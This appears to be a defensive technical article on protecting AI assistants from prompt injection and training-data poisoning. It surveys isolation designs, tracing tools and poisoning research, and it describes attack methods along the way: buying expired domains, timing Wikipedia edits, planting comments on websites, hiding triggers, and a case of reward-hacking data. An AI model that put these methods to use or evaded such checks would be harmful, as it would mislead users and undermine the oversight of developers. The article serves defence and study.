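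The decision to send the email and the recipient's address both come from the clerk's request, so a more precise rule can allow the email even though its text is untrusted. The hidden instruction could still spoil the summary, but it reaches only the isolated model, which can't send anything because it has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023, and both FIDES and CaMeL use it, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

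The table applies these rules to four situations in the invented company.

| Situation | One model, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| The file tells the assistant to send data outside | Rules stop the email | The planner doesn't receive the instruction |
| The clerk asks for an emailed summary | Rules stop the email | The email goes out |
| The clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the file says | Rules stop any consequential action | Rules stop any consequential action |
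| The clerk asks whether invoices need a second approval | The clerk gets the false answer | The clerk gets the false answer |

In version A, the last situation, FIDES checks no rule before giving the answer because it treats a reply to the user as inconsequential. Costa and colleagues note that a system could check replies as well. But a rule against every answer based on untrusted text would stop the assistant from answering any question about supplier files. The manufacturer could instead display the label beside the answer.

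If the assistant could approve payments itself, the integrity rule could catch version A too, because the approval would depend on untrusted text. However, FIDES allows an exception. A company may let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model, since a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. That reasoning works for version B, but the exception would be dangerous for version A, because its false fact fits into one bit. The isolated model would read the supplier's document and answer "no" when asked whether a second approval is necessary, and the planner could then approve the payment.

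### Protection and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings from the AgentDojo benchmark. They paired each task with every attack in its setting, which made several hundred combinations. The next table shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed without an attack. All the agents used GPT-4o.

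| Agent | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One model, with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every injection included in the count, but the count excluded attacks that only changed the wording of a text. The researchers also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in trusted data. A company has to label its own files without knowing where the next attack will come from. If an attacker can edit a file in a trusted folder, the rules don't protect against what the attacker writes there.

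A company might also relax the labels by marking a document as trusted once a prompt injection classifier has cleared it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Version A would pass the classifier's check. The rules also allow a small leak, because an attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data it read.

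Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of its tasks and FIDES with rules completed 50%. This large drop in usefulness is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a "modest loss". The fairer comparison is with the single model under the same rules, which completed 42%.

Part of the loss came from GPT-4o using variables badly or not using the isolated model when it should have. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better. But a better model can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent. The manufacturer would have to keep a person involved in such tasks.

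### Joining application logs to system logs

When the assistant does something unexpected, an investigator needs to find out which text led to it. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Ordinary logs are similarly divided.

An application log, written by the agent's own software, records prompts, responses and the tools that the model called. If a tool runs a script, however, the log may show only that the script finished successfully. A system log, written by the operating system, records which programs started, which files changed and which connections opened, but not the text that led to those events. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same in a system log as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

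A good application log might be enough for the manufacturer's assistant, which can only search files and send email. The gap matters more for agents that can run commands, because one command can start other programs that the agent's software never records.

AgentSight links records of an agent's messages with records of its system events, without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs copy the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them. Others record system events from the agent and every program it starts, directly or indirectly.

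AgentSight connects a response to later events using process ancestry, timing and matching arguments. Ancestry links a program to the agent that started it, even through several intermediate programs. AgentSight also looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response, and checks whether a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in a system event. A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the agent's task.

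The researchers tested this on one prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which covered the attack from the page request to the theft. The second model gave this record a high attack score.

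One case is too few to calculate a detection rate, and the injection test included no harmless sessions from which to calculate a false positive rate. The second model also reads text the attacker wrote, so it may be open to the same manipulation as other screening models. Collecting the records seems to add little running time. Across three coding tasks, AgentSight increased running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%.

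To use AgentSight, the operator must control the computer the agent runs on. A customer couldn't have used it to investigate ShadowLeak, for example, because the affected agent ran on OpenAI's servers. AgentSight's log contains decrypted prompts, which may include passages from confidential files, so it needs at least as much protection as those files.

### Following an action that happens later

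AgentSight can fail to link an action to the agent that caused it when the action happens much later or in an unrelated program. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates a script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. AgentSight can miss this link because the scheduler isn't descended from the agent and the delay is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

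AgentLoupe also uses eBPF, but it labels the things an agent touches. It gives each new prompt a number, and programs that the agent starts inherit it. When one of these programs writes a file, AgentLoupe records the number against that file. Any program that later opens the file picks up the number, even if the agent stopped running hours earlier. Network connections can also pass on the number.

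The next table shows what different tools would record in the scheduled-script case, according to Bao and colleagues.

| Tool | Request to the model | Creation of the script | Later run and connection | Link from the run to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | Yes | If the agent's software reports it | No | No |
| System log that tracks files | No | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the agent's program |
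| AgentSight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for the other tools are based on how those tools work. Bao and colleagues ran AgentLoupe on the case but left a side-by-side comparison on such attacks for future work.

Their second case resembles memory poisoning. In one session, an agent wrote a planted instruction into a file that coding agents read for standing guidance. In a later session, the agent received an ordinary request and ran the planted command. The number on the file linked the two sessions.

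Labels like these can spread until they cover almost everything. If an agent edits a file that every program reads, every program could inherit its number. AgentLoupe limits the spread by giving each independent prompt a new number and storing a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections, so the two successful cases show only that the method can work.

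AgentLoupe also slows tasks down more than AgentSight does. On the same computer, it slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. Almost all the difference came from passing on the labels.

Both tools trace an action to an exchange with the model, but that exchange may have included passages from several documents. To identify the supplier's file, the investigator also needs the provenance record for each passage. Each note in the assistant's memory needs a provenance record too, because AgentLoupe labels whole files. If an assistant keeps thousands of notes in one database file, the investigator probably can't tell from the label which note came from the supplier.

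### From a wrong answer back to its source

In version A, the investigation starts with the assistant's answer. Someone discovers that the clerk paid an invoice without a second approval, and the clerk explains that the assistant said none was necessary. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which searches for the documents that led to such an answer. It requires the question, the wrong answer and access to the whole knowledge base.

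RAGForensics first retrieves the five passages closest to the question. A language model then judges whether each passage is meant to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The system removes the passages that are and retrieves replacements until it has five that don't support the reported answer. This also finds planted passages that ranked just below the original five, which would otherwise move up and cause the same error.

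The researchers tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. That false positive rate is acceptable because RAGForensics examines only a few passages that ranked highly for a question with a known wrong answer. If half of those passages are poisoned, about 97% of its alarms will be correct.

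Attackers who knew about RAGForensics tried to evade it by adding either the correct answer or a claim that the text supported the correct answer. RAGForensics still missed fewer than 5% of the poisoned texts.

It did much worse against attacks that tried to make the assistant refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, introduced a newer method, RAGOrigin, and compared the two. The table shows the share of poisoned texts that each method missed. All the attacks in it except PoisonedRAG aimed to cause such refusals.

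| Attack | RAGForensics, Natural Questions | RAGForensics, HotpotQA | RAGOrigin, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 84% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 77% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 87% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 54% | 0% |

The researchers attribute the failures to instructions in the poisoned texts, which misled the language model that was judging them. RAGOrigin doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It uses a small model to measure how likely the question and the wrong answer become after the model has read a passage. These two measures, and the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the passage, form a score:

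score = (embedding similarity + likelihood of the question + likelihood of the wrong answer) / 3

RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, divides the candidate passages into two groups by score, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. In the main tests, it flagged at most 3% of harmless candidates. A trace took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for an outside model.

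RAGOrigin divides the passages into two groups, and one will have the higher score even when nobody has planted anything. It could therefore flag harmless documents as the cause of an ordinary model error, so an operator needs to check whether poison was responsible. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the suspected passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it.

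Even a correct trace doesn't prove malice. RAGForensics looks for passages that support the wrong answer, and an outdated policy from the finance department could support it just as the supplier's paragraph does. The provenance record shows who supplied each passage, but someone in the finance department has to judge whether the passage was an honest mistake. With only five passages to check, that person could read them all, so the automated methods are most useful when there are many reports or when more poisoned passages rank below the first five.

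A trace may also need to identify specific text within a passage. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that the harmful part may be a short phrase in a much longer text, and proposes tracing the answer to particular characters. The manufacturer could then delete the false sentence from its index and keep the genuine delivery terms.

All of this depends on records that the manufacturer must start keeping before the incident. The table lists the main records for its assistant.

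| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, user and time | Reconstruct what the clerk asked and was told |
| Identifier, hash and rank of each retrieved passage | Find the supplier's paragraph and every other answer that used it |
| Old versions of documents | Recover the paragraph if the supplier has replaced the file |
| Copies of web pages and other tool results | Check text that never entered the index |
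| Tool calls and their details | Find emails or payments that followed |
| Notes read from and written to memory | Delete false notes that outlast the document |
| Versions of the model, retriever and standing instructions | Repeat the question under the original conditions |

The manufacturer must also keep these records long enough to investigate problems discovered late. A false payment rule may go unnoticed until the annual audit, and if the company deletes its question logs after 90 days, it won't be able to reliably identify the other clerks who received the same answer.

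## Screening training data before a model learns from it

An investigator can trace a false answer to a passage in the index if the model retrieved the falsehood from there, but not if the model learned it in training, because it is then stored in the model's weights.

Monitors also have less to observe. The attacker publishes text on a website, and a crawler copies it into an archive such as Common Crawl. Months later a developer downloads the archive, filters it and trains a model, and the manufacturer may adopt that model a year or more after the text appeared. The attacker never connects to either company's network. The developer's firewall records a large download from a well-known archive, which would look the same without the poison. A baseline of the model's behaviour can only start after training, so it would include any falsehood the model had learned.

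### Content that changes after someone lists it

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could get chosen content into well-known training sets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and legally awkward. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, someone else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it receive different content.

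Researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. In a test on their own copy, they replaced only 1,000 images, and the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. An attacker can't alter the captions, so the researchers had to replace images at web addresses whose existing captions suited the attack. They found enough of these within a budget of $1,000.

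They also bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had done so. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

A second attack, frontrunning, relies on timing. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but training sets use snapshots of the site, which copy articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before its article is copied stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though bans and edit limits would probably keep the real figure much lower. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The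 researchers estimated that this would catch 90% of the malicious edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% if the snapshot were held for five minutes.

For datasets distributed as lists of image addresses, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" recommends hashes. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the downloading software discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the datasets examined in the paper now include hashes.

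A hash check prevents split-view poisoning, but it also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of the Conceptual Captions dataset with the images its URLs returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. The researchers had found no attack on this dataset, so a hash check would have discarded 1.8 million apparently harmless images, a false positive rate of 62%. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

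Hashes also do not protect against content that was poisoned before the maintainer listed it. A general web crawl has the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody has an earlier, trusted copy of the web to compare it with.

### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text it takes to implant a trigger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They trained each configuration three times.

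With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

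| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the attack needed. A developer who watches for any source or phrase that exceeds a set percentage of the data would therefore miss the attack, and the same threshold becomes less sensitive as the dataset grows.

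Random checks don't help much either. If the average training document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

In one respect, screening training data is easier than screening a company's files. Developers already discard most of what they crawl, so they can delete a flagged document without reading it, and a false positive rate of 1% costs them little. The false negative rate matters more. If a filter removes a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs n documents in the final dataset has to get

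n / (1 − r)

documents as far as the filter. A filter that removes 90% raises the requirement from 250 to 2,500. This makes the attack more expensive, but it stops only attackers who can't produce the extra documents.

The implanted behaviour, producing gibberish, was only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. They did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

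The researchers also implanted a more harmful trigger, which made a model comply with dangerous requests, but only during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset. No one yet knows whether 250 web pages could implant something equally harmful in a large commercial model.

### From a web comment to a training set

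Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but text planted on the web first has to survive collection and filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely false claims posted as comments on other people's websites are to survive this process. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the pages through tools that developers use to prepare training data.

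| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together removed about 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The researchers did not consider this difference significant. The filters removed pages for reasons that had almost nothing to do with the poison.

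At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. Roughly 6,300 of the 190,000 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The estimate assumes that the attacker can post in every comment section, so moderation and spam filters would raise the number of pages needed. The figure of 250 may also be too low for this kind of attack, because it comes from documents of 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words.

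The comments influenced models trained on them. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. Poisoned text made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. The models became more likely to complete sentences in the favoured company's interest. Ordinary instruction training then removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

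This attack would suit a dishonest supplier. Thousands of comments praising its parts could make a model slightly more likely to recommend them, and the manufacturer's purchasing staff would have no reason to connect that advice with comments on other people's websites.

### Filters for strange or poor text

The most common measure for finding strange text is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the wording poorly:

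perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(word i | earlier words))

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability the model assigns to each word, given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random text has a far higher perplexity because its words don't follow predictably from one another.

The operator has to choose a threshold. *BhashaGuard* (2026), which covers poisoned Hindi training sentences, sets it at the 95th percentile of clean text, so the filter flags about 5% of clean sentences. That rate would be unworkable for alerts that people have to review, but a developer with plenty of text could accept it.

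This kind of filter can detect gibberish, so it would probably catch most of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. Those documents open with ordinary text, which would lower their average score, but a filter can score each part separately. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) does this for a knowledge base, splitting each text in two and looking for a large difference between the halves.

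Filters that flag high perplexity can miss poisoned text that is fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured documents written by language models and planted in a knowledge base. On Natural Questions, their average perplexity was 12.2, compared with 29.0 for the genuine passages. On a collection of financial documents, a standard filter of this kind missed every planted text. Flagging unusually low scores instead would have removed some of the best genuine documents.

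Quality filters have a similar weakness. They combine rules about length, punctuation and repetition with classifiers trained to recognise good writing or well-formed code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI already use against crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes. About two thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of all its samples passed a public filtering pipeline, close to the 95.0% for real code. Even if every rejected sample was defective, about 90% of the defective samples still passed.

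The researchers also tested a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The filters let through 16.4% of its output, but a trivial change in punctuation raised that share to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from these tools already in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public training dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had found no sign that their attacks were in use. Comparing the 564 documents with the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed is misleading, because those 250 all repeated one trigger and these tools produce assorted text.

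Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training, which also filters out some poisoned content. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. A good rewriter is supposed to keep a document's meaning, and false claims are part of that meaning.

### Searching for outliers

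A developer can also convert each training example into an internal representation, such as an embedding, and flag those that lie far from the rest. This can expose examples with an unusual subject or style. For instance, an instruction to transfer money would probably stand out in a collection of maths problems.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors, along with a language model that judged the quality of each example. The dataset contained 5,040 ordinary maths examples and 100 poisoned ones designed to make a model reveal private training data. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal questions and answers on the right subject. Rarity doesn't explain these failures, because poison made up nearly 2% of the dataset, about 12,000 times its share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

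Searching for features that documents share might work better against a trigger. The 250 gibberish documents all contained the same phrase, and a phrase that appears in many unrelated documents but almost nowhere else is worth checking. This search would miss a trigger that is also an ordinary word or name.

### Estimating what each example does

An influence estimate measures an example's effect on the model instead of its appearance. In its simplest form, it compares the model's loss on a chosen output (a measure of how unlikely the model finds that output) with and without the example:

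influence of x = loss without x − loss with x

A large positive value means that example x made the output more likely. Retraining a large model once for every example would take too much computation, so practical methods use the trained model to approximate the difference.

Influence estimates can in principle find fluent poison, including false claims, because they don't depend on how the text looks. But they need a trained model and a suspicious output to start from, so they are better suited to investigating a known problem than to screening new data. If the poison implants a hidden trigger, investigators have no suspicious output to examine until someone discovers the trigger. Repetition also hides each document's effect. Removing one of 250 poisoned documents would change very little, because the other 249 would almost certainly still implant the trigger.

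An example's effect can also depend heavily on the clean data around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean examples can turn weak poison into a working trigger. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on them still answered every question in English.

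The researchers then added 100,000 number lists made without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

The same pattern appeared in three other settings. The table lists how often each model showed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

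| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers, such as harmful advice | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading a marked digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third row, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on its tasks under an instruction that explicitly asked it to aim only at passing the grading script. Developers use such instructions as a safety measure, so that a model will associate cheating with the request and behave well without it. Adding clean examples strengthened that association, and the instruction became a trigger for other bad behaviour.

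Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training tends to attribute it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

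P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the measured 72% isn't independent evidence.

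Training a small model on a suspicious batch of data may not reveal poisoning, because the batch could pass this test and still implant a trigger when the developer combines it with other data. A safer test would use the full mixture, or at least include clean examples of the same task. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining datasets, but they haven't tested this.

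Their language-model experiments covered only the fine-tuning of two small models, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. In the German experiment, Qwen needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, even with plenty of clean data. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a large model trained from scratch on web text.

### Checking claims against known facts

Detecting a false claim in fluent text requires a source of true claims to check it against. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software can extract the claims from a text and check whether the graph contains them.

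In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues poisoned the Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation written by a language model. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. The replacement required 2,000 articles. The researchers' institution, NYU Langone, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned models. A model that has learned a few false claims about vaccines can still answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly.

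The knowledge graph did much better, catching 91.9% of the harmful material with an F1 score of 85.7%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. These figures imply that about four in five of its alarms were correct. However, the system checked the model's answers, not its training data, so it could stop a false claim from reaching a patient but couldn't prevent the model from learning it.

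The same check could run on training documents, though the results might be quite different. A graph can expose false statements only on subjects it covers, and it may flag a true discovery that nobody has added yet. Medicine has large, well-maintained graphs, but no public graph contains the manufacturer's payment rules or a fair comparison of its suppliers. The check also can't detect a trigger followed by gibberish, because that text makes no factual claim.

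### Harm that isn't in the meaning

The number lists in the German experiment contained nothing that a reader, a fact-checker or a classifier could reasonably flag. They are an example of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has no apparent connection to that trait. In the original experiments, this worked only if both models started from the same weights, which made it less useful to an attacker.

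*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works whichever model writes the data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived all 11 data-level defences tested, including having another model paraphrase every example. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

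Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model's internals and auditing its behaviour as well as filtering the data. An audit may not need the exact trigger, but it has to use something fairly close. When Clarke and colleagues gave their cheating-trained model an instruction that only resembled the original one, 9.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 15.7% for the exact instruction. With the similar instruction, 5.0% of the untrained model's answers were misaligned. A short test could easily miss the difference between 9.5% and 5.0%, so an auditor would need hundreds of answers for each candidate trigger.
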